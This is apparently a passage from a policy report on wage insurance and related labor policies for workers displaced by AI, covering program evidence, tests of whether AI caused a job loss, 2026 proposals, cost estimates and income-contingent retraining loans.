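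The result for men aged 55 to 59 is more encouraging but fragile. About half of the gain in employment appeared only in 2012, when it was too late to claim the insurance. The researchers also estimated the effect of knowing about the program, rather than of receiving the brochure. Once they fully adjusted for how they had chosen the sample, they could no longer distinguish the effect of this knowledge on employment from zero.

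### Why the results differ

Hyman and colleagues think stricter rules may explain the weaker results in Canada and Germany. More than 40% of eligible American workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. The deadline helps explain why so few Canadians received payments. It explains less well why employment rose only slightly during the first 26 weeks, when the deadline should have given people an extra reason to find work quickly. The Self-Sufficiency Project also had a deadline, though a longer one, and still had large effects.

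Lack of awareness does not explain the differences well. Canadian researchers made the offer to each person directly, while only about half of eligible Americans knew about their program. In Germany, about two thirds of surveyed men who had not received the brochure knew about the insurance, but only about 1% of the men in the whole study used it in the final three months. The need for advance approval may have put some of them off, but a larger obstacle was that only 6% found any job in that time. Two thirds of the men were over 60, and many of those retired.

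Small samples are a problem mainly for the German study. The Canadian trial had about 4,000 people in each half, so it would probably have detected an effect on employment as large as the American one, although Hyman and colleagues describe its sample as small too.

The American workers may have had more room to improve. In the years after a severe recession, those just too young for the insurance were out of work for nearly a year and a half on average before finding another job. But the researchers found no clear difference between areas of high and low unemployment. Canada's economy was doing well during its trial, according to Voyer, although most participants did not find full-time work within six months.

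The Canadian trial is the more reliable test of cause and effect because it chose at random who got the offer. RTAA is closer to what a government would probably adopt, since it had no 26-week deadline and did not require advance approval. The studies suggest that wage insurance can bring people back to work somewhat sooner, but a government should not budget for an effect as large as the American estimate.

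### Workers under 50 and in professional jobs

The American study measures the effect of wage insurance on people who lost their jobs at about 50. Younger workers might respond differently. 35-year-olds have 30 years to benefit from moving to a growing industry, so a temporary subsidy could encourage more of them to switch. For the same reason, they have more to lose from accepting a poor job too soon. The study has no evidence on either possibility, because nobody that young was eligible.

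The study also provides little evidence about professionals. The certified workers earned about $45,000 on average before the layoff, and only 17% had a college degree. The researchers found no clear differences by education, but the $50,000 limit would have excluded a programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000.

Wage offers may also fall more slowly for unemployed professionals, which would weaken one reason to return to work quickly. If a lawyer's or programmer's offers stay the same for a year, a longer search might lead to a better job.

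## How to decide whether AI caused a worker's loss

Ordinary wage insurance depends on a worker's old and new wages. If a scheme covers only losses from AI, its administrators also have to establish why the worker's pay fell.

Four invented cases show how hard it can be to tell whether AI caused a worker's loss. A freelance translator keeps every client and still translates 500,000 words a year, but the going rate falls from 12 cents a word to 8, so the translator's income drops from $60,000 to $40,000. A computing graduate applies for junior programming jobs for a year without getting one. A call center lays off a support agent after its largest client, a bank, installs a chatbot. A retailer that hired too many people cuts 300 office jobs and tells investors that AI has made the jobs unnecessary.

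AI has probably cost the translator, the graduate and the support agent money, but the translator and the graduate have not lost a job, and the support agent's employer does not use AI. AI has not cost the retailer's staff anything, yet they are the only ones whose employer has stated that AI was responsible.

AI and a recession can also cause a layoff together. Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. An insurer might buy software that can do the work of 40 clerks, keep the clerks until a recession cuts its sales, and then lay them off. If it would have kept them with only the software or only the recession, there is no single correct percentage of the layoffs to attribute to AI. Lawmakers have to choose a standard, such as "the main cause" or "a substantial factor", and the clerks' claim may succeed under one and fail under the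 other.

### How the United States certified trade layoffs

For sixty years, workers could get Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) only if the Department of Labor found that trade had caused layoffs at their plant. Workers or their representatives petitioned the department, and an investigator examined the plant. According to Hyman and colleagues, investigators could subpoena confidential company records. A layoff qualified if imports had reduced the firm's sales, if the firm had moved production abroad, or if it supplied or bought from another firm affected in one of those ways. Approval covered everyone who lost a job at the plant during the relevant period, so nobody had to determine which individual jobs were lost because of trade.

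Investigators still had to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. A furniture factory might lose sales to imports in the same year it installed new machines, and Hyman and colleagues note that deciding between the two took "considerable discretion". The department certified 60.6% of petitions over the life of the program.

Approval rates have varied widely around that average. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, recounts that officials approved none of the first 26 petitions, over more than six years. The original law required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Congress loosened the standard in 1974, and by 1980 the approval rate was 81%. It fell below 15% in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line, even though imports were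 still displacing workers.

Approval also depended on which investigator got the case. Leibenluft cites research by Benjamin Hyman showing that some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry. Hyman also found that workers who retrained through TAA earned about $50,000 more over ten years, so being assigned a strict investigator could substantially reduce a worker's earnings.

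Workers whose petitions succeeded often waited months or years for help, and many others never got any. Competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006. The test of cause does not explain all of that gap, but Leibenluft argues that officials put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones.

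Curnin, Heintze and Johnson (2021) proposed extending TAA to workers displaced by technology. Investigators would no longer need to separate trade from automation, but they would still have to separate both from bad management or falling demand. The rule about suppliers would help the support agent, because the call center supplied the bank, but not the graduate or the translator, who has no employer to investigate.

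AI may also be harder to trace than trade. Governments record imports at the border, but Anthropic notes that official statistics do not yet track AI adoption quickly or in much detail.

### What employers report

A cheaper test would accept the employer's explanation. In 2025 New York began asking employers to disclose whether AI was a reason for a mass layoff. A year later no notice had cited it, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts that employers across the country attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of the total. New York's notices cover only large layoffs in one state, but it is still surprising that none cited AI. Some employers may be giving investors and regulators different explanations.

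Employers' reports of whether AI caused a layoff would be less reliable if money depended on them. If blaming AI brought laid-off workers extra benefits at public expense, an employer could blame AI and let those benefits replace severance pay. Companies that had replaced people with software would blame the economy if blaming AI raised their taxes. The government would need investigators to check these reports, which could bring back the delays of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

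### Displacement without layoffs

A test that starts from a layoff also misses people whom employers never hire. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. Jobs open through ordinary turnover and when firms expand, and firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. A firm dismisses a human only if switching to AI would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs.

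When AI cost as much as a human worker, firms had nothing to gain from dismissals and dismissed nobody. Unemployment still rose by 9.2 percentage points, and about 28 fewer people had jobs. Humans won whenever they competed with AI for the same opening at the same price, but they had to search for openings, while the AI systems saw every opening at once and applied in every period. A program that covered only layoffs caused by AI would have had no claimants in this market.

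The result changes when AI is cheaper. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, 12.2 fewer people had jobs, 7.2 because of layoffs and 5.0 because of reduced hiring. The total was smaller because cheap AI led firms to expand. Firms dismissed about 22 people, most of whom were working again by the end. A layoff test would have covered the dismissed workers but missed people who could not get hired.

Fofanah chose stylized values, so these figures are not forecasts. The model also holds wages fixed, so the translator's problem cannot arise in it. Companies also have less reason to adopt AI that costs as much as a person. But the simulation fits American payroll data in one respect, since most of the employment gap among young people in exposed occupations comes from weaker hiring. The economist Liya Palagashvili made the same point at a Senate hearing in July, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers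 want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

Even if researchers showed that AI had removed 19 of every 100 junior jobs, a rejected graduate could not prove that AI caused the rejection, because employers turn down many applicants in any year and nobody can say who would have filled the missing jobs.

### Four possible rules

Requiring each worker to prove that AI caused their loss would exclude most people with weak claims, but also many with good ones, because someone else usually holds the evidence. A bank's support agent would need the bank's records, and a translator would have to show that lower rates were not caused by more people offering translations.

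Certifying layoffs, as TAA did, makes officials responsible for determining what caused them. Everyone laid off at an approved site gets help, including people who would have lost their jobs anyway. People at a site whose petition fails get nothing, even if AI replaced some of them.

An occupational index avoids investigating individual firms. Leibenluft suggests that workers in designated high-risk occupations or industries could qualify automatically when they lose their jobs. This would be much faster, but occupation is an imprecise guide to whether AI caused a job loss. Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, told senators that job postings in Indiana had fallen 41% since 2022 in occupations exposed to AI and 35% in less exposed ones. If the less exposed occupations show what would have happened without AI, about six in seven of the lost postings would have disappeared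 anyway. An index based on advertised pay would have shown no damage, because it rose faster in the exposed occupations. Workers displaced by AI in unlisted occupations would also get nothing.

An economy-wide trigger starts or increases payments when a national statistic passes a set level. Anthropic proposes the unemployment rate as the main trigger, with stronger policies at about 10% and again above historical peaks. Wage insurance could start before unemployment reached either level.

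Alex Bores, a New York Democrat, proposed an "AI dividend" while running for Congress. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* describes direct payments to Americans, funded partly by a tax on AI use and by stakes in AI companies. The payments would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". The government would still have to determine whether AI caused job losses, but across the whole economy instead of for each worker. The plan as reported sets no threshold for "meaningfully".

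An unemployment trigger needs no such test, but it can miss large job losses. In a labor force of 170 million, another 8.5 million people must be out of work for unemployment to rise from 5% to 10%. If AI displaced three million, the rate would stay below 7%. The trigger would also respond to a recession unrelated to AI, as it would have in 2009, when unemployment reached 10%. The United States has used a trigger to extend unemployment benefits since 1970, and Equitable Growth reports that it has worked so badly that Congress has had to pass temporary expansions nine times.

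Anthropic acknowledges that pay can erode while people keep their jobs, and recommends watching wages and labor force participation as well. At 10% unemployment, its framework would also offer basic support to new entrants, such as the graduate, who can't find work after a documented search.

| Case | Individual proof | Certified layoff | Occupational index | Unemployment trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
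| Translator whose rates fall | Hard to prove | Left out | Covered only if the index tracks freelance pay | Probably left out while still working |
| Graduate never hired | Almost impossible to prove | Left out | Left out unless new entrants qualify | Covered after the trigger if new entrants qualify |
| Support agent | Needs the client's records | Covered if the rules include suppliers | Covered if support work is listed | Covered after the trigger |
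| Retailer's staff | Rejected if the facts come out | Wrongly covered if officials believe the retailer | Wrongly covered if their jobs are listed | Covered after the trigger, whatever the cause |

### Covering everyone who loses a job

A government could avoid the question by covering all displaced workers. Leibenluft favors making most help universal, with extra support for people harmed in unusual ways by a new kind of shock. Universal coverage would get help to workers sooner, because nobody would have to investigate the cause, and would end the unfairness to people who lose their jobs for other reasons. In 1973 President Nixon proposed a similar change, phasing out TAA in favor of better unemployment benefits for everyone.

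The cost depends on what the program provides. From 2009 to 2022, TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each, mostly on training and extended unemployment benefits. About 1.1 million long-tenured workers are displaced each year, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data, so giving them all the same help would cost about $30 billion a year. If AI displaced a fifth of them, roughly the share of job cuts that employers attribute to it, helping only those workers would cost about $6 billion a year, plus the cost of identifying them.

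Wage insurance alone would be much cheaper. The American program for over-50s cost $3,119 per eligible worker. At that rate, covering all 1.1 million workers would cost about $3.4 billion a year, before any savings on unemployment benefits. Testing whether AI caused each worker's loss seems hard to justify at that price. A test could keep costs down in a program that also paid for long retraining, but it would exclude some people whom AI had displaced.

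Covering every displaced worker would still leave out the translator and the graduate, since neither has lost a job. Paying for any fall in income would cover the translator, but also people who chose to work less or had a bad year.

### What Congress would measure

Several bills would improve the evidence. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bipartisan Senate bill, would require public companies, federal agencies and some private companies to report every quarter on layoffs "substantially due" to AI. These employers would also report hires and retraining due to AI, and jobs they had decided not to refill because of it.

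The last of these would capture some of the decline in hiring, but only for positions that someone held in the previous quarter. A company would report a junior programmer who left and was not replaced, but not ten graduate jobs that it would have created without AI. The call center might also fail to report the support agent, because it may not know why the bank ended its contract.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, another bipartisan Senate bill, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and track how workers move between affected occupations, Roll Call reports. Employers would also have to say in mass layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate the percentage of jobs lost to it, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. In the example of the 40 clerks, an employer could defend an estimate of either 0% or 100%. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching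 AI's Labor Market Impacts* also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

Other bills would fund help for workers. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would set up a national board to support training and education for workers in response to AI and emerging technology. A House bill would fund new public jobs with a tax on AI companies that increases as unemployment rises, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a statement from its sponsor's office.

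*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes Senator Ron Wyden's October bill, which combines several approaches. The bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, whatever the cause, and create an allowance for job seekers whom regular unemployment insurance leaves out, such as gig workers. But its "Transition Wages", up to 26 more weeks of support during retraining, would go only to people displaced by technological change, so officials would still need a way to determine what caused each applicant's job loss.

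States may produce evidence sooner. According to Giella, Connecticut's requirement to disclose AI-related layoffs took effect in October 2026, and California's begins in July 2027, with quarterly statewide totals. In Congress, the Clarity Act was still pending in early December. Bills that do not pass before the congressional term ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

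## Wage insurance plans for AI job loss, their cost and their limits

In 2026, think tanks, economists and AI companies proposed wage insurance for people who lose work to AI. They agree on temporary payments to people who end up in lower-paid jobs, but differ on who should qualify and who should pay.

### The 2026 plans

Robert Litan, who co-wrote wage insurance proposals in 1986, 1993 and 2001, returned to the subject in October with *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, a costed plan to protect workers from disruption by AI.

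Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, propose temporary federal payments to people "over a certain age" who have to take lower-paid work because of AI. They don't specify the age, but their example is a 56-year-old. They would fund the plan by taxing owners of capital. They estimate that taxing capital gains and dividends more like wages, with a separate standard deduction so that small investors owe little or nothing, would raise roughly $40 billion a year. They would also end a rule that cancels the tax on an investment's past gains when its owner dies. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that one way of doing so could raise more than $200 billion over a decade.

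Anthropic proposes that the government pay capped, time-limited supplements to displaced workers of any age who take lower-paid jobs. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, the caps would rise and the payments would last longer. Neither Anthropic nor Horwitz and Moller give a subsidy rate, a dollar cap or a cost for the program.

According to Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s Plan to Save Your Job*, OpenAI proposed in April that wage insurance and cash payments start automatically when AI displacement passes set thresholds and continue until the labor market recovers. OpenAI also suggested taxing automated work much as governments tax human work. The revenue would go into a public fund that gives every American a stake in AI profits.

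Marinescu had already combined wage insurance with longer unemployment benefits and retraining in a single program for workers displaced by AI. The Economist called for public wage insurance in a May cover story. The Sling, a competition policy commentary site, is suspicious of such proposals and suggests that AI companies' backers may be behind some of them.

Dynan and colleagues do not commit to one design. They doubt that officials could reliably separate AI from other causes of job loss, but they also see a problem with covering every laid-off worker. If nursing is thriving, for example, a laid-off nurse who could easily find another job at the old wage might take an easier, lower-paid one and let the insurance cover half the difference. As a compromise, they propose covering job losses that look structural. Signs could include a mass layoff, shrinking employment in the occupation, or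 a large drop in earnings in the next job.

Limiting cover to large drops in pay is attractive because officials can measure them without investigating the employer. But if the insurance paid only for drops of at least 20%, someone who had earned $80,000 would get $8,000 a year in a new job paying $64,000 but nothing in one paying $65,000. A deductible avoids this sudden cutoff. With a deductible of 10% of former pay, the worker whose pay fell from $80,000 to $60,000 would have an insured loss of $12,000 and receive $6,000 a year instead of $10,000.

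### What the old American limits would mean for professionals

Reviving RTAA unchanged would exclude many professionals. It covered only workers whose new job paid $50,000 or less, so the worker with the $60,000 offer would get nothing even at age 55. Prices have risen by about half since Congress last set the limits in 2011. The table shows total payments over two years under the old limits, under limits raised by half ($75,000 for the new wage and $15,000 for total payments), and with no limits. The figures do not apply the age and trade requirements.

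| Old pay → new pay | RTAA limits | Limits raised by half | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 → $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $80,000 → $50,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| $80,000 → $60,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| $120,000 → $80,000 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |

The old limit on wages can also leave workers with less money if they take a better-paid job. Someone who used to earn $80,000 would receive $110,000 over two years in a $50,000 job, including the insurance, but only $108,000 in a $54,000 job, which is over the limit.

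Removing every limit would help the programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000, but paying $40,000 to someone who still earns $80,000 would be hard to defend to a cashier who earns $40,000. A reasonable compromise is to cap the payment but not limit the new wage. With a cap of $10,000 a year, the programmer would get $20,000 in total, the same as the worker whose pay fell from $80,000 to $60,000.

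### What a simple scheme would cost

Under a hypothetical plan, the government pays half the gap between old and new wages for two years, up to $10,000 a year, to anyone displaced from a job they had held for at least three years. The plan has no age limit, no limit on the new wage and no test of whether AI caused the job loss.

In the milder case, 70% of displaced workers find a job, and half of those earn less than before, roughly the proportion in the latest federal survey of people who moved between full-time jobs. Their payments average $7,500 a year, which corresponds to a pay cut of about $15,000. The cost per displaced worker is then:

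0.70 × 0.50 × $7,500 × 2 years = $5,250

In the harsher case, 70% still find a job, but three quarters of those earn less and their payments average $9,000 a year. The cost rises to $9,450 per displaced worker. If displacement continues at a steady rate, the yearly bill is:

| Workers displaced each year | Milder case | Harsher case |
|---|---|---|
| 220,000 | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 1.1 million | $5.8 billion | $10.4 billion |
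| 3 million | $15.8 billion | $28.4 billion |
| 10 million | $52.5 billion | $94.5 billion |

The second row roughly matches the current level of displacement, and the first row covers the one-fifth of it that might be due to AI, judging by employers' announcements. Covering all 1.1 million workers in the milder case would cost each member of the labor force about $2.80 a month. LaLonde estimated a cost in that range in 2007 for a limited two-year plan, although prices have risen a lot since then.

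These figures leave out administrative costs and any savings. They depend heavily on how far pay falls, which nobody can predict for workers displaced by AI. A 10% deductible would reduce the milder estimate by up to 40% if those workers had earned about $60,000.

The two tax changes that Horwitz and Moller propose would together raise around $60 billion a year. This would more than cover wage insurance for 3 million displaced workers a year, but not for 10 million in the harsher case. Horwitz and Moller also want to pay for apprenticeships and better unemployment benefits.

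Payroll contributions would be a less dependable source of funding. AI Frontiers points out that social insurance usually needs a large majority of the workforce to pay in. If AI put 10 million of 170 million people out of work, about 6% of contributors would stop paying just as claims rose.

### What changes when many people are insured

RTAA covered a tiny part of the labor market. A larger program could change what employers pay and whom they hire.

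Employers might offer lower wages to insured workers. Suppose a firm would normally pay $60,000 to a worker who used to earn $80,000. If it offers $58,000 instead, it saves $2,000. The worker's income with the insurance falls by only $1,000, from $70,000 to $69,000, and taxpayers cover the other $1,000.

Employers would find it difficult to offer lower wages in most of the economy, because many applicants would have no insurance and would turn the offer down. It would be easier in an occupation that AI had hit hard, where most experienced applicants might be insured. A rule like Germany's, which required the new job to pay the union or local rate, would limit the practice, but local rates could also gradually fall. Lower wages would also encourage firms to create jobs, so some of the employers' savings could go towards extra hiring.

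Insured workers might also take jobs that other people would have found. They did in Davidson and Woodbury's simulation, which Kling criticized for assuming a fixed number of jobs.

Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith report a similar problem in *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs* (2004). They built a model of the labor market and checked that it could reproduce the results of Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, the successful earnings subsidy for single parents on welfare. When they used the model to simulate the subsidy as a full-scale program, subsidized workers displaced other unemployed people and earned lower wages, while workers without the subsidy earned more. Some people also stayed on welfare longer to qualify. Together, these effects changed the conclusion about whether the program was worth its cost.

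The incentive to stay on welfare matters less for wage insurance, because a displaced worker would not have to wait a year to become eligible. The effects on wages and on other job seekers are more relevant, but both results come from models, and no country has run wage insurance on a large enough scale to test them.

Even a moderate loss of jobs among other workers would remove much of the government's saving. Hyman and colleagues estimate that RTAA reduced benefit payments and raised tax revenue by a total of $10,818 per eligible worker. The milder scheme above would cost about $5,400 per displaced worker, including administration at RTAA's rate. If it had the same effect on employment as RTAA and its participants took no jobs from others, the government would gain about $5,400 per worker after costs.

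If half of the extra work would otherwise have gone to other people who drew benefits and paid taxes at similar rates, the program would only break even. At 80%, it would cost about $3,200 per displaced worker, or $3.6 billion a year for 1.1 million workers. A government could reasonably decide that protecting people from large losses is worth that much, but it should not expect the program to pay for itself.

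### When there are too few jobs

Wage insurance pays only people who have found work. If the worker who lost the $80,000 job can't find a new job, they receive nothing, whatever the subsidy rate or cap.

The program therefore spends less as jobs become harder to find, even though more families then have no income from work. In the harsher case above, with 10 million people displaced a year and 70% of them finding work, it costs $94.5 billion. If only 30% find work, the cost falls to $40.5 billion, and at 10% to $13.5 billion.

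The effect on job search would weaken too. If a hundred translators compete for five openings, wage insurance may encourage all of them to apply sooner, but 95 still won't get one of the jobs.

A two-year payment also works better for a single fall in pay than for a series of them. Suppose AI forces the $80,000 worker to take a $60,000 job and, two years later, a $40,000 job. If each claim is based on the most recent wage, the worker receives $70,000 a year in wages and payments for two years, $50,000 a year for the next two, and $40,000 a year after that. The worker would receive more if both claims were based on the original $80,000 wage, but officials would have to decide how many years an old wage should count.

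Current forecasts differ widely on how long people will have other jobs to move to. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects full automation unusually soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation later, and gave 2040 as a median estimate in a November 2026 debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

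A worker who starts a lower-paid job in March 2027 would receive payments until March 2029. If the shorter forecast is right, AI may be able to do the new job before the payments end. On Erdil's estimate, a 45-year-old could have more than a decade of work ahead, so help moving to a new career would be worth much more. Employers may also take years to adopt AI that can already do a job, and some customers will prefer a person.

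In the most extreme scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI leaves 6% fewer people in work after 30 years, or about ten million in today's labor force. They still list wage insurance as a possible response but add subsidies for private jobs, public jobs, earlier retirement, shorter workweeks and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

People may care which of these they get. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans who were asked to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. 39% chose a guaranteed public job as the way to provide income, and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. Gene Sperling (2026) argues in *On AI* that full employment should remain the goal. He criticizes technology leaders for promoting basic income as a way to live with permanent joblessness when the government could try to prevent it.

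Anthropic warns that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment if AI can replace most human work. If disruption outpaced the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would support rules and incentives to control how fast firms displace workers. These would apply to every firm, so that those that slowed down did not lose out to rivals.

Anthropic would expand wage insurance at the highest level of unemployment, which is hard to reconcile with its advice on benefits. It recommends that long-term unemployment benefits move toward the same basic amount for everyone, because paying people according to their old salaries becomes harder to justify after several years. It also warns that some temporary measures could do harm if the change is lasting, because they tie income more closely to employment. Wage insurance both bases payments on old salaries and ties income to employment.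 It could still help people who have jobs at that level of unemployment, but the larger need would be an income for everyone else.

### The case for improving unemployment insurance first

Unemployment insurance already exists in every state and, unlike wage insurance, reaches people before they find a job. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, from The Argument, stresses how hard it is to know whom AI will affect. About ten years ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist, but radiology has remained a popular career. A subsidy for radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need it.

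This is a good objection to programs for particular occupations, but a weaker one to wage insurance for everyone who loses a job, since a radiologist who kept a well-paid job would receive nothing.

Other advocates emphasize how poorly the present system works. In the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (October 2026), Mary Beech recommends higher benefits that last longer, broader eligibility with more uniform rules, employer incentives that don't discourage claims, better service and better data. She also cautions that a separate program for AI would face disputes over eligibility and that Congress might not renew it. The wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting newly displaced workers in 2022 because Congress had not renewed it.

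NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* adds that bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements since 1980 and that each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity. A multiplier that large is most plausible in a recession, when shops and workers have spare capacity.

Benefits in Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages, according to Equitable Growth, while reformers have suggested national rates of 50% to 75%. Higher benefits could keep some people out of work longer, but Equitable Growth cites a study of California from 2000 to 2020 that found little such effect.

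Senator Ron Wyden's October bill, co-sponsored by Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren, would set national minimum standards and extend benefits when unemployment is high. According to Blake, Wyden has also proposed a separate tax on data center operators to help pay for assistance to workers, and would end several of the operators' tax breaks. The bill is unlikely to pass because Republicans control the Senate.

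Longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance help different people. The table compares 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits with two years of wage insurance for the worker who used to earn $80,000. It uses the national average benefit of 47% of previous pay, though state maximums would usually mean less for somebody with this salary. The wage insurance starts with the new job.

| What happens after the layoff | 26 extra weeks of benefits | Wage insurance |
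|---|---|---|
| $60,000 job after three months | $0 | $20,000 |
| $60,000 job after a year | $18,800 | $20,000 |
| $80,000 job after a year | $18,800 | $0 |
| No job for two years | $18,800 | $0 |

Spending on longer unemployment benefits also rises when jobs are scarce. If 10 million people who had earned $60,000 a year were displaced, 30% found work within the usual 26 weeks and the rest used the full extension, the extra benefits would cost about $99 billion. Wage insurance would cost less than half as much in the harsher case, where the same share find work.

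But longer unemployment benefits do little about lower pay in the next job. Even Equitable Growth, which supports most of the reforms, concludes that a better unemployment system would still be unprepared for widespread job loss from AI.

The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) thinks health insurance is the main obstacle to a program for the long-term unemployed. Many Americans get coverage through an employer. After a layoff, they can often keep it under a federal law called COBRA, but they must pay the employer's share as well as their own. If family coverage costs $2,000 a month, six months would use up $12,000 of the $18,800 in the table. Wage insurance does not solve this either, unless the new job comes with coverage.

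Edwards also suggests letting people choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service program, and government work such as the census. This would help where wage insurance is weakest, because it creates jobs as well as subsidizing the people who find them. It would also be an option for graduates who have never been hired and so have no previous wage to insure. It would do less for a displaced professional's income, since few of these jobs would pay close to $80,000.

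If Congress can afford only one reform now, the case for unemployment insurance is strong. It covers people who lose their jobs to AI or to an ordinary recession, and it would still pay something if new jobs did not appear. At present levels of displacement, a capped wage insurance program is cheap enough that Congress could add it, and running one early would show whether the American results hold for younger workers and professionals.

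### Benefits run by unions

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting workers choose between the state's unemployment fund and a "worker choice" fund run by a union or other labor organization certified by the government. The worker choice fund would pay benefits, match people with jobs and connect them with retraining. Employers and workers would contribute through payroll, the federal government would add subsidies, and a fund could charge members more for additional services.

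Hertel-Fernandez wants unions to run the funds for two reasons. Unions know the jobs in their industries and have reason to place people in good ones, which would address the worry that displaced workers settle for poor work. Running the funds would also put unions in contact with many more workers, when only about one in ten belongs to a union. Members could then bargain over how employers introduce AI, instead of only receiving money after a layoff. In polling by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity and Blue Rose Research, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

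Adverse selection could be a problem if each fund had to pay its own claims. A fund popular with translators and call center staff would soon have more claims per member than one popular with electricians, and most of its members could lose work to AI at once. Hertel-Fernandez proposes that the state give each fund enough money to cover its benefits, so the state as a whole would bear the risk. But a fund that spends the state's money has less reason to check claims carefully or move people into work quickly, so the state would need to audit it.

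The plan would also start with little capacity where it might be needed most, because many of the office workers most exposed to AI have no union. Hertel-Fernandez sees this as a reason to begin, since the funds would give those workers a first connection to a union. Employers and politicians who oppose unions would reject the plan because of that connection. Unless the funds also topped up wages in the next job, their members would still bear most of a lasting pay cut.

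## How income-contingent loans share the risk of retraining

Wage insurance does not pay for retraining. The 45-year-old who lost the $80,000 job would have to pay $20,000 for a course before knowing whether it would lead to a salary of $90,000, $60,000 or $40,000. An income-contingent loan covers the course, and the worker repays it only from income above a threshold.

Repayments on an ordinary loan don't depend on income. A worker who borrowed $20,000 for ten years without interest would owe $2,000 a year even if they found no job. In 2018, the economists Dearden and Dynarski and their colleagues blamed this design for much of the distress among American student borrowers, seven million of whom were in default. Some governments guarantee student loans from banks, but Chapman (2016) points out in *Income contingent loans in higher education financing* that the guarantee protects the bank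 against default but doesn't help the borrower. By 2016, about nine countries had a national income-contingent loan scheme. The first was Australia's, which began in 1989.

### The repayment rule

Most income-contingent loans use a rule of this form:

yearly payment = r × (y − T)

Here y is the borrower's income, T is the threshold and r is the repayment rate. A borrower who earns less than T pays nothing. Payments end when the borrower clears the balance or the lender forgives it.

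Suppose the worker's loan has a repayment rate of 9%, a threshold of $35,000 and forgiveness after 20 years. It carries no real interest, so the balance rises only with inflation. The threshold and the worker's pay also rise with inflation, and the table gives all amounts in today's money.

| Pay after retraining | Yearly payment | Time to repay | Total repaid | Loss to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
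| $90,000 | $4,950 | About 4 years | $20,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $2,250 | About 9 years | $20,000 | $0 |
| $40,000 | $450 | Never in full | $9,000 | $11,000 |
| $35,000 or less | $0 | Never | $0 | $20,000 |

If the first three results are equally likely, the state loses an average of about $3,700 per loan, or 18% of what it lends.

The loan insures the cost of the course, which is a small part of what the worker could lose. A worker whose retraining leads to a $40,000 job loses $420,000 over 20 years compared with taking the $60,000 job, and forgiveness reduces that loss only to $409,000. The loan's main benefit is that someone with few savings can pay for a course without risking default.

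### Where the insurance lies and who pays for it

The threshold protects borrowers in any year when their income is low, even if they earn well over their career. If the worker finds a $90,000 job and loses it to AI two years later, repayments stop until their income recovers. Forgiveness limits the total that borrowers repay if their pay stays low throughout their working life.

The interest rate determines how much successful borrowers contribute. A loan without real interest subsidizes everyone who takes it, because the government has to borrow the money. If the government borrows at 2% a year above inflation, the $20,000 loan costs it about $970 when the worker earns $90,000, $1,840 at $60,000 and $12,640 at $40,000, all of which taxpayers cover.

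In England, student loan borrowers who earn more repay more. According to the IFS's *What changes have been proposed to Plan 2 student loans?*, people who started university there between 2012 and 2022 have "Plan 2" loans. They repay 9% of their income above a threshold, and any balance left after 30 years is written off. After graduation, the interest rate rises with earnings, from the rate of inflation to three percentage points above it. Among students who started in 2022, the IFS expects the lowest-earning tenth to repay an average of about £9,500 each and the highest-earning half about £74,000.

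Two proposals from opposition parties show who would benefit from changes to the interest rate and the repayment threshold. The Conservatives would cut the maximum interest rate to the rate of inflation. This would save the top 30% of earners more than £20,000 each on average, but the bottom fifth almost nothing, because they never repay the interest. The Liberal Democrats would raise the threshold in line with average earnings. The largest savings, about £14,000, would go to people between the 20th and 40th percentiles of graduate earnings. The very highest earners might repay slightly more, because they would repay more slowly and accrue more interest.

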